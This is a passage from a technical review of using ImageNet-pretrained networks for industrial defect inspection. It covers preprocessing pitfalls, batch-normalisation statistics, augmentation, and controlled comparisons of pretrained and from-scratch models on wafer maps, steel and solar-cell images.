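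Xie and Richmond (2018), in *Pre-training on Grayscale ImageNet Improves Medical Image Classification*, measured this loss by pretraining an Inception-V3 network on ImageNet with the colour removed. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.5 points. After fine-tuning on 112,120 chest X-rays, its mean AUROC over 14 diseases was 0.771, compared with 0.750 for the colour version, and eight of the 14 gains were statistically significant. On a smaller set of 3,691 X-rays, the difference was not significant. The greyscale pretraining took 16 days on two GPUs. *On the impact of greyscale imagenet pre-training for chest x-ray model transferability* found that greyscale pretraining raised F1 for detecting lung nodules by 1–3% on average. Its ResNet-50 weights are public, so anyone using that architecture can download them instead of repeating the pretraining.

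A simpler repair averages each pretrained colour filter over its three channels to make a one-channel first layer. *A comparison of CNN architectures for Alzheimer's disease detection* (2026) does this for brain scans, and normalises with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging gives a third of the response that copying the image into all three channels would, because copying sums the channel weights. Dividing by 0.5 instead of ImageNet's value of about 0.226 more than halves the response again. Together, these choices reduce the first layer's contrast to roughly 15% of what the copied image would produce. Summing the weights instead of averaging them avoids the first loss without extra computation.

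Normalising with photograph statistics also keeps the contrast of faint defects low. A scratch five grey levels darker than the steel around it differs by 0.09 after scaling, on a range of about 4.4. Dividing by the standard deviation of the factory's own images, say 0.05, raises the difference to 0.39 but amplifies the noise by the same factor. Stretching each image separately increases the contrast further but removes overall brightness, which in an X-ray indicates how thick or dense the part is. For detectors that record 12 bits per pixel, the stretch has to come before conversion to 8 bits, because the conversion merges every 16 neighbouring grey levels into one.

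### Too few pixels, or too many

PyTorch's recipe enlarges the 52 by 52 map to 256 by 256, nearly five pixels per chip, then cuts 16 pixels, or just over three chips, off each side. If the wafer fills the grid, this removes about 64% of the outermost ring of chips, in four arcs at the top, bottom, left and right. A ring of failures along the rim becomes four fragments, and a small cluster at the top edge can disappear while the image keeps its label. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025) switched off this central crop when comparing detectors on factory images. The paper notes that cropping assumes defects never occur near the border and can inflate scores by removing false alarms.

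Enlarging the map also causes errors. PyTorch uses bilinear interpolation, which fills new pixels with a blend of their neighbours. Halfway between a failed chip (255) and the background (0), the blend is 127.5, practically the code for a pass, so each failed chip on the rim gains a thin false border of passing chips. Chu and Chung avoid this with nearest-neighbour resizing, which only copies existing values. But going from 52 to 224 pixels this way makes 36 chips in each row four pixels wide and 16 of them five pixels wide. Copying every chip exactly four times gives 208 pixels, and adding eight blank pixels on each side brings the map to 224 without distortion or cropping.

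A wafer map 52 pixels wide, with one pixel per chip, is too small for ResNet-50 to handle well without enlargement. The network halves the width and height five times, so the last layer has a 2 by 2 grid in which each cell covers a quarter of the wafer. Enlarging the map to 224 pixels gives a final grid of 7 by 7, where each cell covers about 7.4 chips in each direction. A scratch may be only one chip wide, so it has to remain detectable in a summary of about 55 chips. Enlarging also multiplies the pixels to process by almost 19 and adds no information. At that size, an earlier layer with a 28 by 28 grid has cells less than two chips wide, but its features are simpler.

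ResNet then averages the final grid into one list of numbers, which weakens information about where a pattern was. Tolani therefore skipped the averaging and kept all 100 cells as separate inputs to the head. WaferGuard's small network averages as ResNet does but still scored 0.99 on local edge defects. Layers trained on wafer maps can apparently encode position before the average, but a frozen backbone cannot learn to do this.

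Padding a small wafer map instead of enlarging it keeps each chip at one pixel, but a 52 by 52 map covers only 11% of a 160 by 160 input, so an average over the whole image would mostly reflect blank space. In *Learning Wafer Map Defects with a Channel-Attentive DenseNet and Dual Pooling*, Vishvajith, Gokularaman and colleagues (2026) add a channel that marks valid chips and average only over areas that contain them.

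Camera images can lose small defects when they are shrunk to fit the network. Reducing an image from 4,096 pixels across to 224 leaves a crack ten pixels wide at about half a pixel. Baitieva and colleagues measured the effect of input size on 12 product categories. The detector PatchCore compares pretrained features of each image region with a stored collection from good parts, while RD4AD trains a second network to reproduce a pretrained network's features on good parts. "Cleared" is the share of good parts that a detector passes when its threshold lets 2% of defective parts through.

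| Input size | PatchCore AUROC | PatchCore cleared | RD4AD AUROC | RD4AD cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.883 | 33.4% | 0.872 | 35.0% |
| 256 | 0.916 | 40.9% | 0.907 | 44.7% |
| 512 | 0.941 | 60.0% | 0.825 | 41.3% |

Doubling the image size from 256 to 512 pixels raised PatchCore's AUROC by only 0.025, but PatchCore cleared 50% more good parts. RD4AD got worse at the larger size. Baitieva and colleagues attribute the difference to which layers each method uses and how much of the image a single feature covers. In a larger image, the same filter covers a smaller piece of the part, so features tuned to whole objects at 224 pixels may no longer suit it.

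Larger images also take longer to process. On MVTec AD, a standard benchmark with defects made in a laboratory, *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) raised its score for locating defects from 92.1 to 95.0 out of 100 by increasing the image size from 224 to 448 pixels. At 224 pixels, its vision transformer processed 85.3 images per second. A smaller transformer at 448 pixels processed 72.6 images per second and scored 94.4. On a fast production line, shrinking the network therefore lowers the score less than shrinking the image.

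Another fix is to cut the picture into tiles at full resolution, but an image 4,096 pixels on each side then needs 64 passes through the network at 512 pixels. *Towards High-Resolution Industrial Image Anomaly Detection* (2025) found that mixing in features from a half-size copy of a 2,048-pixel image generally helped, while copies at very low resolution could hide subtle defects. For tiny faults on industrial boards, *Cross-Scenario Industrial Defect Detection via Domain-Robust Training and Metric-Aligned Selection* (2026) rearranges each two-by-two block of values into four channels, so halving the grid discards nothing. However, the added layers have no ImageNet weights and must learn from only the defect images.

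### Stored batch statistics

ResNet-50 and many other convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers. During training, such a layer takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each channel over the current batch of images and computes

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned weights. In use, the result for one part shouldn't depend on which other parts share its batch, so the layer switches to stored averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. In a downloaded network these averages describe ImageNet. Take a channel with a stored mean of 0 and a stored deviation of 1. If smooth steel gives it values between 0.1 and 0.2, the normalised channel hardly varies and the next layer has little to work with.

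fchollet (2020), in *Transfer learning & fine-tuning*, a guide to the Keras library, recommends keeping the stored averages fixed even while fine-tuning the other weights, because updating them can suddenly destroy what the network has learned. Keras fixes them automatically when the engineer freezes such a layer. Some other libraries keep updating the averages after the weights are frozen, so a supposedly frozen backbone can change during training.

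The alternative is to re-estimate the averages from inspection images. It needs no labels and one pass through the data, but the evidence for it is mixed. *K for the Price of 1* (2018) tried it with a MobileNetV2 pretrained on ImageNet, on four sets of photographs:

| What changes | Flowers | Aircraft | Cars | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 80.2 | 43.3 | 51.4 | 45.0 |
| Head and stored averages | 79.8 | 38.3 | 43.6 | 57.2 |
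| Head, averages, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ | 86.9 | 65.6 | 75.9 | 74.9 |

Re-estimating alone lowered accuracy on three datasets and raised it by 12 points on CIFAR-100. Training $\gamma$ and $\beta$ as well raised accuracy on every dataset, by up to 30 points over training the head alone. These parameters are a tiny share of the weights, so the method is attractive for a factory with few images. The smallest datasets may be an exception. *One-Shot Domain Incremental Learning* (2024) cites work by Yazdanpanah and colleagues in which removing $\gamma$ and $\beta$ could improve transfer from a few examples.

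Re-estimating the averages can also address a deployment shift. *SPARC* (2026) did this with eight good images of the new lot, for three anomaly detectors that share one backbone. On two benchmarks with a shift, image AUROC fell by 0.5 points and the score for locating defects rose by 2.1. Mixing the new averages with the old ones raised both scores, by 1.5 and 4.0 points. On two benchmarks without a shift, the gains from mixing were 0.2 and 1.7 points. These results support the conclusion of *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) that the benefit of such adaptation needs testing in each setting.

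Batch-normalisation averages re-estimated from a small sample can also be unreliable. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) used 512,000 ImageNet images to re-estimate the averages of its ResNet-50s, because rare, very large values made smaller sets unreliable. Gharbage and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing batch normalisation in ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which works on each image separately and stores no averages. This requires weights pretrained with group normalisation, which are less widely available.

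### Augmentations that change the label

Augmentation helps only if the label stays correct. The standard ImageNet procedure takes a random crop covering 8% to 100% of the image and resizes it to the network's input size. Part of a dog is still recognizable as a dog, but cropping a wafer map can remove the feature that defines its class.

An experiment by Tolani shows how much the position of failed chips matters. For the class "Center", the same network reached an F1 of 0.71 when trained on maps with the failed chips scattered at random over the wafer, 0.92 when they were scattered only among positions at a similar distance from the middle, and 0.96 when the maps were left intact. For scratches, the three scores were 0.28, 0.35 and 0.70. Random crops destroy information about both the distance from the middle and the arrangement of the failed chips. Only the class "Near-full", where most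 chips have failed, should survive cropping, because the count of failures alone was enough for an F1 of 0.95.

Rotating or flipping a wafer map doesn't change its class, because the classes depend on shape and distance from the centre. Chu and Chung rotate by any angle, and Vishvajith and colleagues use rotations and flips to add examples of rare classes. Quarter turns combined with flips give eight exact versions of each map. Other angles require resampling, which can break up a line one chip wide. For assembled products, the same operations can make the label wrong, since a correctly mounted diode looks like one mounted backwards when the image is rotated by 180 degrees.

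Changing the colours of training images is harmful when brightness or hue carries the information the network needs. *Physically informed machine-learning algorithms for the identification of two-dimensional atomic crystals* (2022) kept colour changes within 10%, because stronger changes could make the crystal flakes disappear from images labelled as containing them. On the grey wafer map, halving the brightness turns every fail into a pass, and inverting the brightness swaps "fail" and "no chip". Inversion is reasonable for electron microscope images, where defects can appear either dark on bright or bright on dark.

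A random crop from a surface photograph labelled "defective" often contains only good surface. Gharbage and colleagues forced 70% of their crops to include part of a defect. The network then trains on a far higher share of defects than the production line produces, so the engineer has to set its rejection threshold on uncropped images with a realistic mix of good and defective parts. *Learning-based Defect Recognition for Quasi-Periodic Microscope Images* (2020) relabelled crops of 128 by 128 pixels as good if less than 1% of their area was defective and as defective if more than 10% was, and left out the rest. Both methods need outlines of the defects, and the second also mislabels small defects as good. A defect of 12 by 12 pixels, for example, covers only 0.9% of such a crop.

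### Texture and shape

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture. When shown images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the networks mostly classified them by texture, while people mostly classified them by shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) traced the preference partly to how the networks were trained, and found that a network can contain shape information that barely affects its decisions.

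In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticised the blended images because the texture filled the background as well as the object and brought contours and colours with it. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 28% when they cut the image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. On the shuffled images, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe kept 62%. Shuffling also creates artificial edges, which may cause part of the drop.

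An older ImageNet network appears to depend heavily on small local shapes. That may suit cracks and pits in steel, but it is poorly suited to recognizing how failures are arranged over a whole wafer, because a scratch near the rim and a short piece of an edge ring can look the same up close. Burgert and colleagues tested no inspection images, but smoothing away texture hurt performance most on their satellite images, which resemble surface inspection images in having few distinct objects.

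The usual fix is to use weights from a newer training recipe. Kornblith and colleagues found that some of the techniques in such recipes make frozen features worse, so the newer weights work best with fine-tuning. Blurring the training images also makes a network rely more on shape, but in inspection it can erase hairline scratches along with the texture.

An engineer can run the same kind of removal test on the factory's own model. When Tolani deleted every failure from the wafer maps and trained on the bare layouts, the network still reached a macro-F1 of 0.38 across eight classes and an F1 of 0.90 on edge rings. Some of the score on intact maps may therefore come from cues about which product is on the wafer, and those cues can disappear when the factory changes products.

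## Wafer maps: pretrained networks against networks trained from scratch

Most assumptions built into a network for photographs don't hold for wafer maps, so ImageNet weights should help less here than on other inspection images. Two public collections are large enough to test this, but few researchers have trained the same network on the same maps with and without pretraining.

### The two public collections

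In 2015, Wu, Jang and Chen published WM-811K, a dataset of 811,457 wafer maps from about 46,000 production lots (batches of up to 25 wafers). Engineers labelled only 172,950 of the maps, 147,431 of them (85%) as "None", according to *One-Class Classification for Wafer Map using Adversarial Autoencoder with DSVDD Prior* (2021). That leaves 25,519 maps with a named defect pattern, about 3% of the collection. A "None" map may still contain failed chips, as long as they form no systematic pattern.

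Wang, Xu and colleagues published the second collection, MixedWM38, in 2020. A wafer can have several faults at once, and most of the collection's 38,015 maps combine two, three or four basic patterns. The 38 classes are one normal class, eight single patterns and 29 combinations.

| Pattern | WM-811K, labelled | MixedWM38 |
|---|---|---|
| None / normal | 147,431 | 1,000 |
| Edge-Ring | 9,680 | 1,000 |
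| Edge-Loc | 5,189 | 1,000 |
| Center | 4,294 | 1,000 |
| Loc | 3,593 | 1,000 |
| Scratch | 1,193 | 1,000 |
| Random | 866 | 866 |
| Donut | 555 | 1,000 |
| Near-full | 149 | 149 |
| Two patterns | – | 13,000 |
| Three patterns | – | 13,000 |
| Four patterns | – | 4,000 |

The counts for Random and Near-full are identical in the two sets, which is probably not a coincidence. If MixedWM38 reuses those maps, a network pretrained on one set and tested on the other will have trained on some of the test wafers.

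MixedWM38 is easier to work with than WM-811K because all its maps are 52 by 52 positions. *GenAI or not GenAI* (Battiato, Lanza and colleagues, 2024) reports 632 different map sizes in WM-811K, from 6 by 21 to 300 by 202. However, MixedWM38 is less representative of factory production, because 97% of its maps show a defect pattern.

In WM-811K, Tolani found 92 maps that appear in both the training and test parts of the supplied split, and three pairs of identical maps with conflicting labels. A random split is riskier, since wafers from one lot often share a fault and can end up in both parts. Tolani's macro-F1 of 0.856 is a useful reference point for this dataset because it comes from a split that keeps wafers from the same lot, and identical maps, in the same part, while many higher scores come from easier splits.

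### High scores without a control

A frequently cited accuracy for ImageNet weights on wafer maps is 95.56%. *A Comparative Analysis of Semiconductor Wafer Map Defect Detection with Image Transformer* (Nath, 2025) reports that Bhatnagar, Arora and Chaujar obtained it in 2022 with VGG19, an older convolutional network. They compared VGG19 with MobileNet, ResNet and DenseNet, but all four networks were pretrained, so the comparison doesn't measure how much pretraining improved accuracy over training from scratch. They also merged the eight defect classes of WM-811K into four. Confusing two classes that were merged together counts as a correct answer, so the 95.56% can't be compared with scores for eight classes.

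In Nath's own test, on 9,000 maps spread evenly over nine classes, VGG-19 scored 65% and the transformer DeiT 90.8%. Nath trained some networks from scratch and fine-tuned others, but doesn't report which. DeiT's F1 for Near-full maps was 0.995, but the set has 1,000 of these maps and WM-811K has only 149 labelled ones, so most must be altered copies. Unless Nath kept all copies of a wafer on the same side of the train-test split, the test set contains wafers that the networks had trained on.

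Mohammad and Ryu (2025), in *Semiconductor Wafer Map Defect Classification with Tiny Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned ViT-Tiny, a transformer with about 5.7 million weights pretrained on ImageNet. Trained on 80% of MixedWM38, it reached 98.4% accuracy on the other 20%. Eight convolutional networks with ImageNet weights scored between 82.5% (MobileNet-V3) and 96.9% (AlexNet). AlexNet dates from 2012 and is far less accurate than the other seven on ImageNet itself, yet it beat the much newer ConvNeXt, which scored 89.5%. This fits the finding by Fang and colleagues that ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to performance on images that don't look like web photographs.

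Mohammad and Ryu didn't train ViT-Tiny from random weights, so its 98.4% doesn't establish a transfer gain either. A gain is plausible with about 30,000 training maps, because Matsoukas and colleagues found that transformers benefit from pretraining even with hundreds of thousands of medical images. But wafer maps have only three possible values per position, and a network may need far fewer examples to learn them.

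### A controlled test with hundreds of maps

*An Efficient Detection Method for Wafer-Test-Induced Defects* (2025) does include a from-scratch control. It deals with failures caused by the test equipment, which presses fine needles onto each chip's contact pads. If the needles don't get through the oxide on the pad, a good chip registers as failed, and if they press too hard, they can pierce the pad and ruin the chip. These failures leave their own pattern on the wafer map, and an engineer who spots it early can correct the machine before it spoils more wafers.

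Neither public collection was suitable, since WM-811K contains no test-induced defects. The team gathered 1,026 maps from production, about as many as a typical chip product yields in total. The maps fell into four classes: good, test-induced, local and edge. The team split them at random three times, with 739 for training and 287 for validation.

One study trained VGG16 from scratch, with a frozen ImageNet backbone, and with fine-tuned convolutional layers. The frozen version beat the from-scratch version and a support vector machine (a classical classifier) on accuracy, precision, recall and F1, by up to 17.4%. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy to 100%.

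The size of the gain is less certain, because VGG16, with more than 130 million weights, is a poor choice for training from scratch on 739 maps. Raghu and colleagues found on retina images that pretraining partly compensates for using too large a network, and the same may be true here. A network the size of Tolani's, with 3.5 million weights, would have been a stronger baseline.

The 100% may also be optimistic, because the team had no separate test set and used the validation maps to decide how far to shrink the network. Each validation set had only 51 test-induced maps, so a network that catches all 51 could still have a true escape rate as high as about 6% at 95% confidence.

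In the shrinking experiment, removing three of the deepest layers left the accuracy at 100%, while removing three of the first layers lowered it. The team then removed more of the deep layers until they had cut computation by 83.7%, still without losing accuracy. The useful part of the ImageNet weights was apparently in the early layers, as in the medical experiments, although accuracy that stays at 100% cannot reveal small losses.

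### The WaferGuard comparison

WaferGuard's documentation appears at first to show the opposite result. The project trained a small convolutional network with 424,000 weights from scratch on MixedWM38 and compared it with MobileNetV2, a compact network pretrained on ImageNet that has 2.6 million weights, including its new head. In the first phase, the backbone of MobileNetV2 stayed frozen, and each network had eight yes/no outputs per map, one for each basic pattern.

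| Pattern | Small network, from scratch (F1) | Frozen MobileNetV2 (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Donut | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Center | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Near-full | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Loc | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Edge-Ring | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Scratch | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Edge-Loc | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.978 | 0.900 |

Frozen ImageNet features were good enough for patterns that fill much of the wafer or sit in its middle. They fell behind on small clusters, thin lines and patterns at the rim, where the correct label depends on exact position or on a shape one or two chips wide.

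In the second phase, WaferGuard gave both networks a new head that chooses among all 38 classes. It trained the head first, then unfroze the last two convolutional blocks and trained them with steps a hundred times smaller. The small network scored a macro-F1 of 0.974 and MobileNetV2 scored 0.967, so the gap shrank from 0.078 to 0.007. Fine-tuning the frozen backbone may well have closed the gap, but the task changed at the same time. In MixedWM38, Edge-Loc and Edge-Ring never occur on the same map, and neither do Center and Donut. A network that predicts each of the eight patterns separately has to learn these rules, whereas the 38 classes already exclude those combinations. Since Edge-Loc and Edge-Ring were two of MobileNetV2's weakest patterns, the new output format alone could have closed part of the gap.

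The remaining gap of 0.007 corresponds to only roughly 40 of the 5,700 maps in WaferGuard's test set, which was 15% of the total. The documentation gives one score per network. On different data, Tolani's scores varied by about 0.01 from one random start to the next.

Other differences between the networks make even the first-phase gap hard to interpret. MobileNetV2 received maps enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, after a small learned layer had reduced four input channels to three. The small network received the original 52 by 52 grid in three channels. The architectures also differ, and their numbers of weights differ by a factor of six. Most importantly, WaferGuard never trained MobileNetV2 from scratch. A score of 0.85 from scratch would mean that the ImageNet weights had raised its first-phase score by 0.05, while a score of 0.97 would mean that they had lowered it by 0.07. WaferGuard's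 result therefore can't measure negative transfer, but it does support training a small network from scratch when tens of thousands of labelled maps are available, because that network took less computation and performed at least as well.

Another small network does about as well on the same set. *WaferSegClassNet* takes up 0.51 megabytes, starts from contrastive pretraining on the wafer maps themselves (explained below) and averages 98.2% accuracy. The results for all 38 classes then look like this:

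| Network | Starting weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny (Mohammad and Ryu) | ImageNet | 98.4% accuracy |
| *WaferSegClassNet* | Wafer maps | 98.2% accuracy |
| Small network (WaferGuard) | Random | 0.974 macro-F1 |
| MobileNetV2 (WaferGuard) | ImageNet | 0.967 macro-F1 |
| AlexNet (Mohammad and Ryu) | ImageNet | 96.9% accuracy |

The test sets differ, so the order within the table means little. Macro-F1 and accuracy are close here because nearly all the classes are the same size. With about 30,000 labelled maps, good networks score between 96% and 99% whether they were pretrained or trained from scratch. If pretraining makes a difference, it will be when there are fewer labels.

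### Pretraining on unlabelled wafer maps

WM-811K has 638,507 unlabelled maps, and a working factory produces more every day. In-domain pretraining uses such maps to learn initial weights suited to wafer maps, without the colour filters and photograph statistics learned from ImageNet.

Byun and Baek (2020) pretrained their network on wafer maps, although their paper's title, *Mixed Pattern Recognition Methodology on Wafer Maps with Pre-trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, sometimes gets it counted among studies of ImageNet transfer. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a map into a short code and then rebuilds the map from it. They copied the compressing half into a classifier and trained it on labelled maps from WM-811K, shrunk to 26 by 26 positions. In a tenfold test, it outperformed the same classifier started from random weights, a comparison that most studies lack.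 Accuracy ranged from about 85% for the Loc and Scratch patterns to 100% for Donut and Near-full.

The pretraining didn't help the classifier recognise combinations of patterns it hadn't been trained on. Byun and Baek overlaid pairs of single patterns to make 580 mixed maps. The classifier identified both patterns in 69% of maps for the best-recognised type of mixture and 40% for the worst.

In *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Wafer Bin Map Defect Pattern Classification*, Kahng and Kim (2021) pretrained a network with a contrastive task instead of reconstruction. The network must match an altered copy of a map to the original among many other maps. This requires features that change little under the alteration but differ between wafers. They then fine-tuned the network on the labelled maps. They report that pretraining on a very large number of unlabelled maps improves classification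 substantially when labels are scarce.

Scores at different label counts come from a later method by Jo and Kim, also at Korea University, whose abstract appears in Semiconductor Engineering's *Wafer Bin Map Defect Classification Using Semi-Supervised Learning*. Their network trains on labelled and unlabelled maps together. It predicts the label of a slightly altered map and, when its confidence is high, is trained to give the same label to a heavily altered copy. One common heavy alteration blanks out a square of the image, which can delete the defect from a wafer map, so Jo and Kim keep the square away from the regions that matter for the decision. They report their lead over Kahng and Kim's method in per cent without making clear whether they mean percentage points or relative improvement, so the figures below are given as small ranges.

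| Share of labels used | Kahng and Kim's method, macro-F1 | Jo and Kim's method, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.78–0.79 | 0.841 |
| 10% | 0.82–0.83 | 0.856 |
| 25% | 0.86 | 0.874 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.891 |

The newer method does better with 5% of the labels than the older one does with 10%, so a factory could match the older method's result with less than half the labelling work. The advantage nearly disappears at 50%, as expected if the starting point matters less as labels accumulate. Another baseline, a method by Manivannan, appears to do worse with 50% of the labels than with 25%, so some of the baselines may not have been running at their best.

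Even 5% is a lot of labels by factory standards, as many as 8,600 maps. But if the sample follows the overall class mix, only about seven of those maps are Near-full and 28 are Donut. Macro-F1 weights rare patterns like these as heavily as the common ones.

The gain doesn't always come from adding unlabelled maps. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Utilizing the Mean Teacher with Supcontrast Loss for Wafer Pattern Recognition*, trained a ResNet-18 on 10% of WM-811K and used the rest without labels. They added a "mean teacher", a slowly changing average of the network that supplies target answers for the unlabelled maps, and a contrastive loss that uses only labelled maps and makes the features of maps in the same class more similar.

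| Training | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 alone | 79.2% | 78.9% |
| With mean teacher | 81.1% | 81.3% |
| With contrastive loss | 84.1% | 83.0% |
| With both | 84.6% | 83.4% |

The contrastive loss, which needs no unlabelled maps, raised accuracy by 5.0 of the total 5.5 points. Adding hundreds of thousands of unlabelled maps then raised it by another half a point. Wei and colleagues report single scores, and the F1 for Edge-Loc fell from 60% to 56% with both the loss and the maps added, so half a point could easily be noise.

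Unlabelled production maps can also harm training, because they include patterns that belong to none of the known classes. *SWaCo* notes that such maps degrade semi-supervised methods, and addresses this by using the available labels during pretraining. *SemiWaferNet*, a 2026 model, assigns provisional labels to unlabelled maps in three rounds and calibrates the selection to let fewer wrong labels through. It reports 98.72% accuracy on WM-811K, but if its test set has the usual share of "None" maps, a model that always answers "None" would already reach 85%.

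In-domain pretraining outperformed random weights in Byun and Baek's control, and ImageNet pretraining did so in the study of test-induced defects. Neither study compared the two kinds of pretraining. A factory with a large archive of its own maps can do this with little work, since the in-domain pretraining needs no labels, and the result would be a better guide for its own products than either study.

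### Photograph features and hand-made measurements

Some recent systems use a pretrained backbone without training it further. *Defect Wafer Map Detection*, from the test-equipment maker Teradyne, passed wafer maps through DINOv2, a transformer that Meta trained without labels on a very large collection of photographs. The engineers trained several standard classifiers on the fixed features, and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, did best. Correcting some wrong labels then raised accuracy by about 2%, and adding a few simple measurements, such as the yield and the distance from the centre of the failed chips to the centre of the wafer, raised it by another 2%. If DINOv2's features had fully recorded where the failures lie, these measurements should have added almost nothing. The gain fits the frozen MobileNetV2's trouble with position. The study did not include a network trained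 from scratch for comparison.

Frozen features can also fail. *SemiFA* (2026) tested CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match photographs with their captions, on 140 wafer images in nine classes. CLIP classified 29 images (20.7%) correctly, compared with 11.1% expected from guessing. *SemiFA* concludes that contrastive pretraining on natural images doesn't transfer to wafer maps without adaptation. This is fair for CLIP used without adaptation, but it would be too broad for pretraining on photographs in general, because fine-tuned ImageNet networks do well on MixedWM38.

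Part of the difficulty is that the class definitions are conventions, which a network cannot learn from photographs. *Zero-Shot Multi-Class Wafer Map Classification with Rule-Ordered Prompts* (2026) uses a general text-and-image model with no wafer training. The model receives each map along with written rules for the shape, location and boundaries of six patterns. The order of the rules determines which class the model should choose when a map partly fits more than one description.

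Battiato and colleagues compared methods for classifying wafer maps at the chip maker STMicroelectronics, and fine-tuning a large pretrained model gave the best result on the eight-class version of WM-811K. The model was PaliGemma, a vision-language model from Google with three billion weights. They compared it with convolutional networks and with classical methods that used 59 hand-designed measurements per map, such as the density of failures in 13 regions and the outline of the largest cluster. The table gives mean F1 over four folds, with training times for WM-811K.

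| Method | WM-811K, eight patterns | MixedWM38, single patterns | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma, 224 pixels | 94.2 | 99.0 | 25 hours |
| VGG16 | 91.2 | 98.3 | 41 minutes |
| ResNet | 90.8 | 98.6 | 22 minutes |
| XGBoost on 59 measurements | 88.5 | 98.4 | 13 minutes |
| SimpleNet, a small network | 77.5 | 81.7 | 5 minutes |

Battiato and colleagues don't report whether VGG16 and ResNet started from ImageNet weights, so the table can't show how much transfer helped. They also gave background and good chips the same value, which hides most of the wafer's layout. Tolani found that this layout could predict some defect classes with no failures visible, but the networks still scored about 91 with most of it hidden. The study's splits balanced the classes but didn't keep wafers from the same lot together, so the WM-811K scores may all be somewhat too high.

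XGBoost, another method built from decision trees, ran on ordinary processors and came within a point of the much larger networks on MixedWM38's single patterns, a result that reflects how easy those maps are as much as how good the method is. On WM-811K it was less than three points behind VGG16 on average, though its score varied by more than four points between folds. An engineer considering a pretrained network for wafer maps should therefore compare it, on the same split, with the same network trained from scratch and with a tree model trained on hand-made measurements. The tree model shows whether the task needs a deep network.

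## Steel, solder joints, wire bonds, solar cells and X-rays: measured gains and losses

Researchers working on other inspection images have more often trained the same network from several initializations, a control that most wafer-map studies lack. Their results differ widely. On hot steel, ImageNet weights cut false rejects by more than 90%. On solar cells they hardly changed the score, and on solder joints they did worse than weights pretrained on solder-joint images. Training time and network type probably explain much of the disagreement.

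### ImageNet weights against random weights

The largest gain comes from a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Steel Surface Defect Detection* (Hemmingsson and Olsson, 2026). It uses images from Swerim, a Swedish research institute for industrial materials. A camera that records one row of 4,096 pixels at a time photographed steel wire, rod and strip at 800 to 1,100 °C, usually while the steel moved at 3 to 8 metres per second. Of the 28,932 labelled images, about 91% show no defect and 228 show cracks, the rarest class.

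They trained ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with about 86 million weights, for 50 passes through the data. To offset the imbalance, they multiplied the loss on each image by

$$w_c = \frac{N}{k\,n_c},$$

where $N$ is the number of training images, $k$ the number of classes and $n_c$ the number of images in class $c$. With these counts, a mistake on a crack costs the network about 115 times as much as a mistake on good steel. The test set had 3,939 good images and 400 defective ones, and the last two columns below come from adding up the thesis's confusion matrices.

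| Start | Backbone | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 | False rejects | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | trained | 94.9% | 0.695 | 403 | 15 |
| ImageNet | fine-tuned | 96.6% | 0.924 | 35 | 14 |
| Random | frozen | 86.4% | 0.551 | 912 | 45 |
| ImageNet | frozen | 98.9% | 0.969 | 32 | 6 |

With fine-tuning, the transfer gain in macro-F1 is 0.229. Almost all of it comes from fewer false rejects, since the two networks let through nearly the same number of defects. Balanced accuracy barely reflects this difference because "no defect" is only one of five classes. The network trained from scratch rejected 10% of the good steel, but this lowered its average recall by only about two points.

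A test with fewer labels gives reason to doubt that the gain is really this large. Hemmingsson and Olsson compared a network that started from random weights with one that started from ImageNet weights, after pretraining both on steel images. The random-start network had a macro-F1 of 0.740 with 5% of the labels and 0.719 with all of them. Twenty times as many labels brought no improvement, so something other than a shortage of labels was holding it back, perhaps the short training schedule or the constant learning rate. The gain from ImageNet also grew from 0.09 with 1% of the labels to 0.23 with all of them, whereas transfer gains normally shrink as labels are added.

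The other reason is that Hemmingsson and Olsson split the images at random within each class, so neighbouring tiles from one strip may be in both the training and test sets. That probably raises every score in the table, and it may favour some starting weights over others.

Swerim had earlier trained a YOLO-family convolutional network on the same images, also starting from ImageNet weights, and reached a macro-F1 of 0.989 on a different split. The best transformer on that split reached 0.941. The usual approach of training a convolutional network from ImageNet weights with plenty of labels therefore still did best on these steel images.

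On solar cells, ImageNet helped much less. An electroluminescence image records the light a solar cell gives off when current runs through it, which makes visible many cracks and inactive areas that the naked eye can't see. Torpey, Pratt and Klein (2024), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Pretraining Paradigms for the Detection of Defects*, had 642 such images with a label for every pixel, covering 15 kinds of defect and 13 normal features such as the ribbons that connect cells. They trained the same segmentation network, with a ResNet-50 backbone, for 1,000 passes from each of these starts:

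| Start | mIoU | IoU weighted by class frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.486 | 0.542 |
| ImageNet, with labels | 0.508 | 0.562 |
| ImageNet, contrastive (MoCo v2) | 0.508 | 0.562 |
| ImageNet, contrastive (SimCLR) | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| COCO, with pixel labels | 0.544 | 0.589 |
| Solar cells, contrastive (SimCLR) | 0.517 | 0.571 |

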